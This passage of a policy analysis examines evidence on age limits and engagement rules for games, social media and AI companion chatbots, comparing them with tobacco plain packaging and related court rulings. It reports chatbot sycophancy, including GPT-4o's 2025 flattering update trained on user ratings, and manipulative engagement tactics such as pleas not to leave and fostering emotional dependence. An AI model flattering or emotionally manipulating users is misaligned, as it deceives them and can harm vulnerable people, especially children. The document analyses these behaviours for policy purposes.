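Play increased slightly after both sets of rules. Heavy play rose even more over the same weeks in countries as different as Belgium, Russia and Sweden, so the researchers do not think the 2019 rules backfired. A comparison with players elsewhere in East Asia found no significant difference either way. Heavy play also did not fall among 10,000 profiles that the researchers followed through the change, including some that seemed to play from abroad afterwards and may have been using a VPN (software that disguises a user's location).

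Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy failed. Their data can't support much confidence in that, because they don't include players' ages. Tencent, a very large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and the rules stopped all of them from playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The researchers had decided in advance that a change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice only if it was at least twofold. For even a perfectly effective rule to halve the rate, minors would have needed to be half of all heavy players.

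Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 rules, so the share of minors may once have been higher, but it is unlikely to have been that much higher. The study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce heavy gaming in the population as a whole, but it provides little evidence about their effect on teenagers.

Unity's customers are also mostly small developers. Tencent said it was complying with the limits, but a company with three employees may be unable to check every player's identity. If teenagers moved from the big companies' games to small ones, their total playtime could have fallen while play in the Unity data rose. Other teenagers may have borrowed an adult's account, a known loophole. They do not seem to have opened new accounts in large numbers, since new installations fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million. Playtime records broken down by age would settle much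 of this, but companies have not given them to independent researchers. Zendle and colleagues did not measure well-being, so even a clear fall in play would not have shown whether teenagers were better off.

### South Korea's midnight cut-off

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea's "Cinderella law" barred companies from providing online games to under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* describes how the system disconnected young players at midnight. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of players' own reports suggesting that the law did not reduce playtime, though people are poor at estimating how long they play.

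The law exempted mobile games, so teenagers had a legal substitute as much gaming moved to phones over those ten years. The government cited this shift as a reason for repealing the law. Zendle and colleagues suggest studying the repeal itself. If the cut-off was having any effect by then, play after midnight should have risen once it ended.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, named ten platforms that it thought the law covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Companies that break the law can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but there are no penalties for children or parents. Parents cannot give permission for an under-16 to hold an account. The law exempts messaging services and online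 games, and children can still see whatever a platform shows to people who are not logged in.

The regulator's first figures, reported by Social Media Today, showed that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But many people hold several accounts, as Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* points out, and the regulator's report did not include the number of new accounts children had opened. Like a count of seized cigarettes, the total is therefore a weak measure of how much use fell.

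The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, who answered questions just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
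| had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| had used YouTube in the past four weeks | 78.0% | 73.6% (not significant) |
| used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| had used Pinterest, which the law did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |

After the law, account ownership fell by a fifth, but use fell by only a twentieth. Many children who lost an account kept watching without one. Only roughly one in seventeen of those who had an account before the law stopped using the restricted platforms altogether, or about 3% of the whole sample.

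Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that gave their age as 16 or over, and 18% said the age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN. The regulator blames the platforms, and the children's answers mostly support that, although the regulator has an interest in blaming poor compliance rather than the design of its law.

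Many children planned to keep using social media despite the ban. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 365 young Australians in the weeks before the ban took effect. Among those who used social media, a quarter intended to stop, 34% to continue without an account, and 35% to find a way to keep one.

### Independent studies of the Australian law

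The regulator's survey has no comparison group, and its two rounds fell at different times of the school year. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to solve these problems with a regression discontinuity design. This method compares people just below a legal threshold with people just above it and assumes the two groups are otherwise similar. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months should resemble one who has just turned 16, except that the law applies only to the younger one.

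Barnes and colleagues found no clear gap in daily social media use at the threshold, but their study was far too small to detect one. It compared 49 teenagers just below the threshold with 38 above it. The estimated gap was 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −92 to +83, which rules out almost nothing. The study was planned to detect a gap of 45 points, an enormous effect for a law in its first three months.

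Their raw figures are a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would put the law's effect at an 18-point fall. Half of that comes from the rise among the older teenagers, a group of only about a hundred, and that rise may be a fluke. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use hardly changed, from 51% to 49%.

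Another team surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a research brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87% of those aged 16 to 18. Age probably explains some of that gap, because younger teenagers tend to use social media less anyway. The researchers judged that about a quarter of the younger group were obeying the ban. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was about 5% two months later.

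They attribute the collapse to what teenagers' friends do. Teenagers said they would give up the platforms only if two out of three of their peers did. Those who obeyed found it harder to keep up with friends, felt more bored, and were seen as less popular. The BFI brief contrasts this with smoking, where well-connected young adults tended to quit together. If popular teenagers stay on a platform, other teenagers have a reason to stay too.

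In the regulator's survey, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, so beliefs about what is normal had started to change even though behaviour mostly had not. News coverage may have caused this change, and the fall to 5% suggests it was not enough. Stricter enforcement could still change the result, because a platform that actually closes children's accounts removes a child's friends at the same time.

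Estimates of how many children still use the platforms vary, partly because the studies covered different ages, periods and apps. Industry data in Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, Snapchat after social media ban* (2026) put the figure for 13- to 15-year-olds much lower than the surveys did, but all the studies found that many children were still using the platforms.

### Where young Australians went, and how they felt

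The clearest increase in the regulator's survey was in messaging. Children also played online games slightly more often, and more of them used Pinterest and BeReal, which the law did not cover at the time. Use of Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the regulator counted it as a restricted platform. The children did not report using AI chatbots more often.

Barnes and colleagues asked teenagers whether they had changed how they spent their time. More had increased their use of messaging apps than had reduced it, and the reverse was true of AI companions. But this pattern also appeared among those over 16, so the law may not have caused it.

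Some substitution still serves the purpose of a rule. A group chat has no ranked feed and no autoplay, so a child who moves there from TikTok avoids the features that worry legislators most. That is more like a smoker switching to nicotine gum than to illegal cigarettes. Evasion also made children's use less visible to parents. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%.

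Of these government cases, only Australia's had an evaluation that measured well-being before and after the restriction. Children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and general well-being did not change. But the law had hardly reduced use, and most of the children were still on the platforms, so the result does not show whether using less social media would help them.

Opinion surveys can make the law look more beneficial. FOSI (2026), an American family safety organisation, reported that most Australian parents and children saw benefits for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some accounts. But in the regulator's survey, only 11.5% of children said the law had affected them positively, and 65% said it had made no difference. People who approve of a law may credit it with improvements that a before-after comparison of the same children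 does not find.

### Character.AI and the under-18s

In late 2025 Character.AI, which was facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It reduced their daily chat time before closing the feature to them, and offered them other ways to use the characters, such as interactive stories. The company restricted access by age and left the chatbot unchanged for adults, including whatever made it appealing.

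This could have been one of the most informative cases, because a whole group of users lost a companion within a few weeks. Yet nobody seems to have published data on how many teenagers stopped, gave a false age or moved to another app, or on how they felt afterwards. Australian experience suggests that what teenagers did would depend mostly on the age check. General assistants were also an obvious substitute.

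### Replika's change of character

The best-documented change to the design of a companion chatbot came in February 2023, when Replika's maker removed erotic role-play after enforcement action by the Italian data protection authority. Users kept their accounts and could still talk to the same named companion. But it now rejected sexual advances that it used to accept, and many users felt that it had become someone else.

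*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares Reddit posts from before and after the update. Expressions of sadness, anger and disgust increased, as did words connected with mental health problems and talk of refunds. People who post about an app are probably more attached to it than those who don't, and users who didn't care about the change, or who left and felt relieved, had little reason to post. The comparison therefore cannot show how the average user reacted.

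Within weeks the company gave the old version back to people who had joined before the change. A law requiring the change would not have allowed that. Australian smokers also disliked their new packs, but no seller could legally offer them the old ones.

Later research found similar reactions elsewhere. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a study by De Freitas and colleagues of the Replika change and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. The study drew on 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 people. After both events, people wrote more negatively, described a loss more often, and more often wanted the old version back. The paper also describes work by Do and colleagues, who compiled 30 disruptions to AI companions and found immediate increases in posts expressing anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts.

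Regulators who want to make AI companions less appealing should take that distress seriously, but it does not show whether the change was good for people in the long run. Smokers who quit are often anxious and irritable for weeks, and that is not evidence that they should have kept smoking. To find out whether Replika users ended up more or less lonely, researchers would have had to follow the same people for months, including those who left the app and its forums.

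### OpenAI's flattering update and the loss of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Early reactions did not reliably predict lasting appeal, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

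When OpenAI reversed the update, it removed an engaging feature from a product with hundreds of millions of users almost overnight. The company could compare how often people came back in the week before the update, during it and after the reversal, but it has not published those figures. The episode therefore shows that a company can undo such a change quickly, but not how the change affected use or well-being.

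In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026. Under the hashtag #keep4o, people described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold and robotic.

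Attachment was only one reason users complained. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts, of which 402, or 27%, expressed some kind of bond with the model. Others came from people who had built their work around it, and many objected to losing the choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on a much larger collection, in which about 15% of posts described experiences with GPT-4o, about another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and about 10% concerned user rights and AI governance.

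These counts describe a protest movement, not ChatGPT's users in general. They don't measure how many people used ChatGPT less, moved to a rival or got used to GPT-5. The new model also differed from the old one in many ways, including its abilities, so nobody can attribute the reaction to a loss of warmth alone.

### Companion chatbots under China's 2026 rules

China has the closest equivalent to a plain-packaging law for chatbots. Since 15 July 2026, its rules on humanlike AI services have forbidden companies to induce emotional dependence and have banned virtual partners and relatives for minors. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied users' reactions on the social network RedNote between April and August, using 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies.

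Several large providers restricted or shut down the companions that users had created, while others adjusted their services and carried on. The researchers do not claim that the rules caused any particular closure. Still, users of the closed services lost the whole product while a law that regulated much narrower things was being introduced. Tobacco companies never responded to plain packs by taking cigarettes off the market, because the packaging rules left the cigarette itself unchanged. A company whose chatbot appeals mainly because it acts like a devoted partner may decide that a version without that behaviour isn't worth selling, or that the legal risk is too great.

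Some users compared the companies and argued that if one service could stay open, the others had chosen to close. Others replied that the services differed in their safeguards and intended users. Providers also varied in how much notice they gave and whether people could export their conversations. This probably affected how badly users reacted, since Do and colleagues had found that several reactions were worse when people got little support through the change.

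Some people moved their companion to another app, where the same thing might soon happen again. Others tried to rebuild it on their own computers from saved conversations, but many lacked the equipment and skill, and the result did not always seem like the same companion. Yuan and colleagues did not set out to count how many people did either, or to measure their well-being. Rules that work through companies cannot control a companion that runs on someone's own computer, just as they cannot control illegal cigarette packs.

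## What AI laws restrict and how courts treat such rules

China regulates how companion chatbots treat their users, and by September 2026 twelve American states had also passed laws on these products. On 17 September the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules. Most of the provisions resemble measures governments have already applied to tobacco.

| Kind of measure | Tobacco example | Chatbot equivalent | Where |
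|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | health warnings and the Quitline number on packs | notice that the user is talking to an AI; referral to a crisis service | all 12 US states |
| Reduction of appeal | plain packaging | limits on flattery, simulated feelings and rewards for use | most of the 12 states, for minors; China; EU proposal |
| Default setting | cigarettes kept out of sight in shops | memory or notifications off at first | California, for minors; EU proposal, for memory |
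| Limit on access | minimum age for buying cigarettes | bans for minors, or access only through parents | China; Connecticut; Australia, for some content; EU proposal; British plan |
| Price | excise | none | nowhere |

Default settings have the loosest match among tobacco rules. Australian shops must keep cigarettes out of sight, but adults can still ask for them, much as users can turn on a feature that is off by default.

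None of these laws raises the price of using a chatbot, although tax is the tobacco measure with the longest record of reducing use. Many chatbots are free, so a percentage tax on their price would have no effect, and a tax on subscriptions would push people towards the free versions. A government could instead charge companies for each hour of use, but the charge would apply to homework and programming as well as simulated romance. A tobacco tax, by contrast, falls on a product that harms nearly everyone who uses it.

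### The state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the laws at the start of September. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help.

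A notice that a chatbot is a machine is closer to a list of ingredients than to a health warning, because it identifies the product without mentioning any harm. California's first chatbot law, passed in 2025, goes a little further by making companies disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The crisis referral works like the Quitline number on a cigarette pack, but users see it only when they seem to be in danger.

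Ten of the twelve laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, also gave companies extra duties towards minors. Companies generally had to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, engagement tactics such as points and rewards, and emotional manipulation, for example by discouraging a child from asking adults for help. They also had to give parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time.

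Washington's law, among the more specific, targets "manipulative engagement techniques". Its examples include excessive praise and pretending to be distressed when a child wants to end a conversation. The law would cover the plea "I exist solely for you". It less clearly covers a chatbot merely saying it has one more thing to tell the user, the tactic that kept people longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

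A duty to take reasonable measures is also looser than anything in Australia's packaging law. A regulator has to decide whether the company tried hard enough, and a company that tried quite hard may still have a chatbot that flatters children.

Connecticut took a stricter approach, barring companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. The rule limits access, but a company can avoid that limit by changing the chatbot's design.

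Most of the state laws protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Colorado instead requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, and its attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the draft suggests that Colorado and California will accept largely the same techniques. California's proposed regulations allow facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's unsupported statement. False ages have been a problem under Australia's social media law, where more than a third of the children who kept accounts had one that gave their age as 16 or over.

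### New York's list of unsafe features

In October 2026, New York passed a much tougher law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

The engagement clause in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is weak. It bars a chatbot from producing outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". On a natural reading, a company may still train a chatbot to keep children talking as long as its safety measures still work.

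Other clauses do more to reduce a chatbot's appeal. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is alive or has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the child, present outputs as its own opinions, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". It also may not ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. The flattery clause has better evidence than most, because a randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy slightly lowered adults' satisfaction with other people. Ambrose nevertheless advises legislators not to scapegoat sycophancy.

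The New York attorney general can expand the list by regulation to include other features that simulate companionship. If companies found a substitute for a banned feature, as tobacco companies did with colour names on Australian cigarette packs, the state could respond without waiting for a new law.

The law also reaches well beyond companion apps, covering any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as customer service and internal business use. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a general assistant like ChatGPT seems to be covered. There is a good case for this breadth. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that separating companions from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, and most people who use AI for companionship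 use general products.

The law also affects adults, because a company may provide the listed features only after checking that a user is not a minor. Users who have not passed that check get the children's version. Until the state issues its own regulations, companies can accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either requires no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

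Companies will find it hard to know exactly what the law forbids. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be ordinary encouragement or illegal flattery. The law applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single sentence might violate it. Because language models are unpredictable, no company can promise that its chatbot will never praise a child too warmly.

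### California's default settings

Adam's Law, California's second chatbot law, was signed on 10 September 2026 and relies more on procedure and defaults. Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must submit to independent audits and assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed model. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

For children, memory and push notifications must be off by default. According to a California Senate summary, the default settings also include time limits, and only a parent can change them. TikTok's 60-minute limit had almost no effect on teenagers, who could enter a passcode to keep using the app. Having to persuade a parent is a bigger obstacle, provided the parent is paying attention and the company knows the user is a child.

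The new law also replaces a 2025 rule requiring chatbots to remind known minors to take a break every three hours. California has in effect moved from requiring a warning to setting a default. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so it gains less from not knowing their ages than it would under most of the other state laws.

### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

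Until 2026 the European Union regulated companion chatbots only through broader laws. In May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that it had no specific legal framework for them. The Digital Services Act already required online platforms to protect minors' privacy and safety. The Commission's guidelines under that law, published in July 2025, recommended measures such as making children's accounts private by default, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

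Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act covers chatbots. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes its main requirements. Chatbots that minors can use must not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they must not use a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Companies must assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although small companies are exempt from the monitoring.

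Article 14 also covers chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games. These services may not activate the chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and opting out must be easy. These rules are much like a ban on tobacco displays, because they affect how often children come across a chatbot but not its personality.

A survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, described by Galissaire (2026) in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, provides some support for this rule. Among those who used AI inside social media, 57% said they spent more time on it than they would like, compared with 59% for companions and 45% for general chatbots. The teenagers were judging their own use, and the survey does not show that the chatbot's placement caused the difference.

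The proposal does not ban attachment, so somebody has to decide when a child who finds a chatbot comforting and returns to it every day has become dependent. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American consumer groups, counts a user as emotionally dependent if the user's behaviour or statements indicate reliance on a chatbot as "a primary source of emotional support or social connection". A company could measure such reliance more easily than harm. But the definition would include an isolated teenager whom the chatbot helps, and a company could lower its count by turning such teenagers away.

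Roeingh also worries that Article 14 does not mention how companies train their models, even though training can produce the agreeable, human-like behaviour that fosters attachment. This gap seems smaller than it sounds, because the proposal applies to a system's behaviour whatever the cause. A company whose training produced too much of this behaviour would have to change the training or suppress the behaviour.

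Under the proposal, children under 13 could use chatbots only through tools controlled by their parents. The rules for certain social media and video platforms are stricter. Children under 13 could not have accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have supervised accounts, and those 15 or older could have independent ones. Galissaire questions whether evidence supports treating chatbots more leniently. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general chatbots at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Parents who underestimate their children's use are unlikely to control it closely. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

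All of this is still a proposal. The Commission has been gathering feedback, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change the proposal before it becomes law. The Parliament has already favoured tighter limits on access. In its *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents give permission.

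### What a chatbot may remember

Memory is the feature on which the three sets of rules differ most clearly.

| | Rule for minors | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| New York | no use of health, well-being or personal matters that the child mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | none stated, even for safety |
| California | memory off by default | a parent can switch it on |
| EU proposal | no use of earlier conversations by default | use allowed where safety requires it |

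Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday evening that she feels lonely. On Tuesday the chatbot asks whether she feels better, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks kind, but over several months she may come to rely on the chatbot instead of looking for friends. If the company cannot use Monday's conversation, Tuesday's conversation cannot build on it, and she has less reason to feel that the chatbot knows her.

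Now suppose she told the chatbot on Monday that she was thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday she asks for help writing a letter to her friends. A chatbot with access to Monday's conversation could recognise a possible farewell letter, but one without access might simply help her write it.

Under the EU proposal, the company could use what she said on Monday to protect her. But to know when her safety requires it, the company has to keep her old conversations and check new ones against them, so the record that the rule was meant to make harmless still exists. One solution would be to keep a separate safety record that can trigger a crisis response but has no influence on ordinary conversation, so that the chatbot doesn't greet her as if it were a friend.

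Even that would be doubtful under New York's law, which restricts any use of such information, with no exception for benign purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a less dramatic example, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to connect the two.

Acting at once would reduce the risk, because a parent who is told about a conversation the same day can remember it later. In a credible and imminent emergency, California's law requires the company either to notify a linked parent or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Immediate action would not address less urgent disclosures, which become worrying only when a child repeats them for weeks.

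Trials found that memory in AI products had little effect on users' attachment within a month, so the benefit of making these products forget is harder to predict than the loss of warning signs. The European exception for safety therefore seems better designed than New York's rule.

### China, Australia and Britain

China's rules, in force since July, ban inducing emotional dependence, which reduces the products' appeal, and ban virtual partners for minors, which limits access. The Chinese internet regulator's December 2025 draft also required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave without obstruction. The regulator could apply a rule on leaving to gentle delaying tactics as well as emotional pleas.

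Australia mainly restricts what chatbots may show children or discuss with them. Its online safety codes have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. Companies must keep minors away from sexual conversations and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. This can require age checks, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do not cover flattery or simulated affection, so Australia, the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco, has no similar rule for chatbots.

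The British government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that most teenagers use ChatGPT as a confidant, not as a romantic partner, so a ban on romantic chatbots would not cover this use.

### Plain packaging in court

Tobacco companies challenged Australia's plain packaging law mainly by arguing that it took their trade marks without paying. The Australian constitution allows the federal parliament to acquire property only "on just terms". In August 2012 the High Court upheld the law by six judges to one. The majority accepted that the companies could no longer use their logos on packs, but held that there had been no acquisition because neither the government nor anyone else had gained any property.

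Philip Morris also challenged plain packaging under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Its Hong Kong company bought the Australian business in February 2011, ten months after the government announced plain packaging, and then claimed compensation as a foreign investor. In December 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, because the company had reorganised itself to gain the treaty's protection when it could already foresee the dispute. They therefore did not decide whether plain packaging breached the treaty.

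Philip Morris's case against Uruguay is a better guide to that question. Uruguay had required warnings on 80% of the pack and allowed only one variant per brand. In 2016 a tribunal considered the merits and rejected the claim. That decision and the later World Trade Organization rulings give governments considerable freedom to restrict a harmful product's branding. Neither the tribunal nor the World Trade Organization had to decide whether a government may control the content a product delivers to its user, which is the main legal problem for chatbot rules in the United States.

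### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so even tobacco rules have been hard to defend in court. A federal appeals court struck down graphic warnings for cigarette packs in 2012, though another accepted a newer set in 2024. The United States has never required plain packs.

Courts ask first whether a rule restricts speech, and then whether it does so because of the content. A rule based on content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling need and choose the least restrictive way of meeting it. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this test to a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck the ban down, partly because the research showed a correlation between games and aggression but not that one caused the other. Most research on heavy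 chatbot use also shows only correlation, and there is very little on minors.

The ruling closest to engagement design concerns a 2024 California law on social media feeds. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged the law.

| Californian rule for minors | Result |
|---|---|
| no personalised feed without a parent's consent | a federal appeals court refused to block it, September 2025 |
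| like counts hidden by default | the same court blocked it |
| no notifications at night or during school hours without a parent's consent | a trial judge blocked it, December 2024 |

The appeals court would not reject the rule on personalised feeds before hearing the facts, because it thought that whether such a feed is a form of expression depends on how the algorithm works. The Supreme Court had left a similar question open in 2024, for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The appeals court did object to the rule on like counts, because a like count conveys a particular message and the court found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children. The trial judge objected to the notification rule partly because other kinds of apps could still send notifications.

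Even a mild default setting is therefore open to legal challenge. Hiding like counts is a smaller change than removing a personalised feed, yet the requirement to hide them fared worse in court. California's new rule against chatbot notifications could face a similar objection, though it covers a different product and rests on different evidence.

Warning requirements are also vulnerable in court because they force companies to speak. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have required social media platforms to show young users notices about the platforms' health effects. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI is safer because the disclosure is factual and undisputed. Age checks have also become easier to defend, at least for sexual material, because the Supreme Court upheld them for pornographic websites in June 2025.

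No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. A federal judge in Florida considered the question in May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who used Character.AI. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that early stage and let product liability claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals ruling.

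New York's law is likely to test whether courts treat a chatbot's words as speech, because its limits on flattery, opinions and claims of friendship all depend on what the chatbot says. If courts do, the state will probably have to meet the strictest First Amendment test. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, has already called the law vague and raised First Amendment concerns. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Companies have less to dispute about particular words under California's approach, which emphasises risk assessments and audits, but they might still object to having to publish the assessments.

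### Juries and addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm caused by their platforms' addictive design. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state child safety law, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million. The New Mexico case concerned child predators and misleading safety claims, so it is much weaker evidence than the Los Angeles verdict of how juries see features such as autoplay.

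Lawsuits over addictive design treat a platform as a product. In Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, the lawyer Dov Grunschlag explains that the plaintiffs focus on infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations rather than other users' posts. They argue that a company has a duty to take care, especially with young people, or that it is liable for a defective product even without fault. The companies invoke the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content. Grunschlag considers these questions unresolved, and a verdict that depends on them could be overturned on appeal.

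Section 230 will probably help chatbot companies less, because a chatbot writes its own replies. Winters and colleagues propose that state laws define chatbots as products, which would settle part of the dispute over liability before a case reaches court. In October 2026, eight states instead sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults.

A jury decides one plaintiff's case after the harm has happened. It has to separate a platform's effect on that person from the effects of school, family and earlier illness, which is harder for depression than for a smoker's lung cancer. The verdict also does not specify exactly what a company should change. But the threat of damages can deter companies from using tactics that no legislator thought to list, and it can protect adults, whom most of the new chatbot rules leave out.

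Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who interviewed Grunschlag, hopes that lawsuits will restrain AI companies as the settlement of the 1990s restrained tobacco companies. He cites the fall in American adult smoking from 43% to 12%. About three-fifths of that fall came before the main settlement of 1998, when roughly 24% of adults still smoked. The settlement also reduced smoking partly by raising prices, because tobacco companies immediately charged smokers more to cover their payments. A company with a free chatbot cannot pass on its legal costs to users like this, so damages would reduce use only if they led the company to change the product or start charging for it.

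## Whether the tobacco evidence carries over to AI products

People who cite tobacco as a precedent for AI design rules rarely spell out the argument. In full, it has four premises:

1. Australia made cigarette packs less attractive by law, and fewer people smoked as a result.
2. Engagement features do for AI products what branding did for cigarettes.
3. People who use these products less come to less harm.
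4. Legislators can define the features precisely enough for a regulator to check that companies obey.

Even writers who favour the comparison do not claim it is exact. Moses concludes that the tobacco model "should inspire, not constrain" the regulation of technology. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) concedes that "AI is not tobacco, of course", but treats smoking as a guide to how the law might develop. It also credits lawsuits against tobacco companies with bringing about plain packaging, which in fact came from legislation.

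### Whether plain packs reduced smoking

The first premise is probably true, but the estimated effect of the 2012 packaging changes was only about half a percentage point. One objection is that this estimate is too uncertain to serve as a precedent, both because it includes the effect of larger warnings and because one comparison with New Zealand found no effect on smoking prevalence.

Supporters of plain packs have a good argument that the Australian law was so cheap that even a tiny effect would justify it, but that argument does not carry over to AI. The Australian government's figures imply that having one fewer smoker is worth about A$18,000. The government could calculate this because researchers had spent decades measuring what smoking does to health, whereas nobody can put a similar value on having one fewer heavy chatbot user.

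The share of smokers who disliked their pack rose by 26 percentage points, while the estimated number of smokers fell by about 3%. The tobacco evidence therefore gives legislators no reason to expect that a less engaging chatbot would lose a large share of its users.

Plain packs may do more over several decades, because smokers start young. Moses quotes a 2006 American judgment which found that no more than 5% of smokers start after age 24. If teenagers never take up smoking, there will eventually be few smokers of any age. Chatbots attract new users of all ages, and in a survey cited by Bernstein, 52% of Americans used one every week. The effect of a rule that protects only children would therefore not spread through the population in the same way.

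### Logos and engagement features

A cigarette pack advertises the brand to other people as well as to its owner. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Architects of Addiction*, researchers call cigarettes "badge products" because smokers take the pack out many times a day and leave it on the table. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private. Branding also helps persuade people to buy a product, whereas autoplay or a chatbot's plea not to leave affects people who are already using it.

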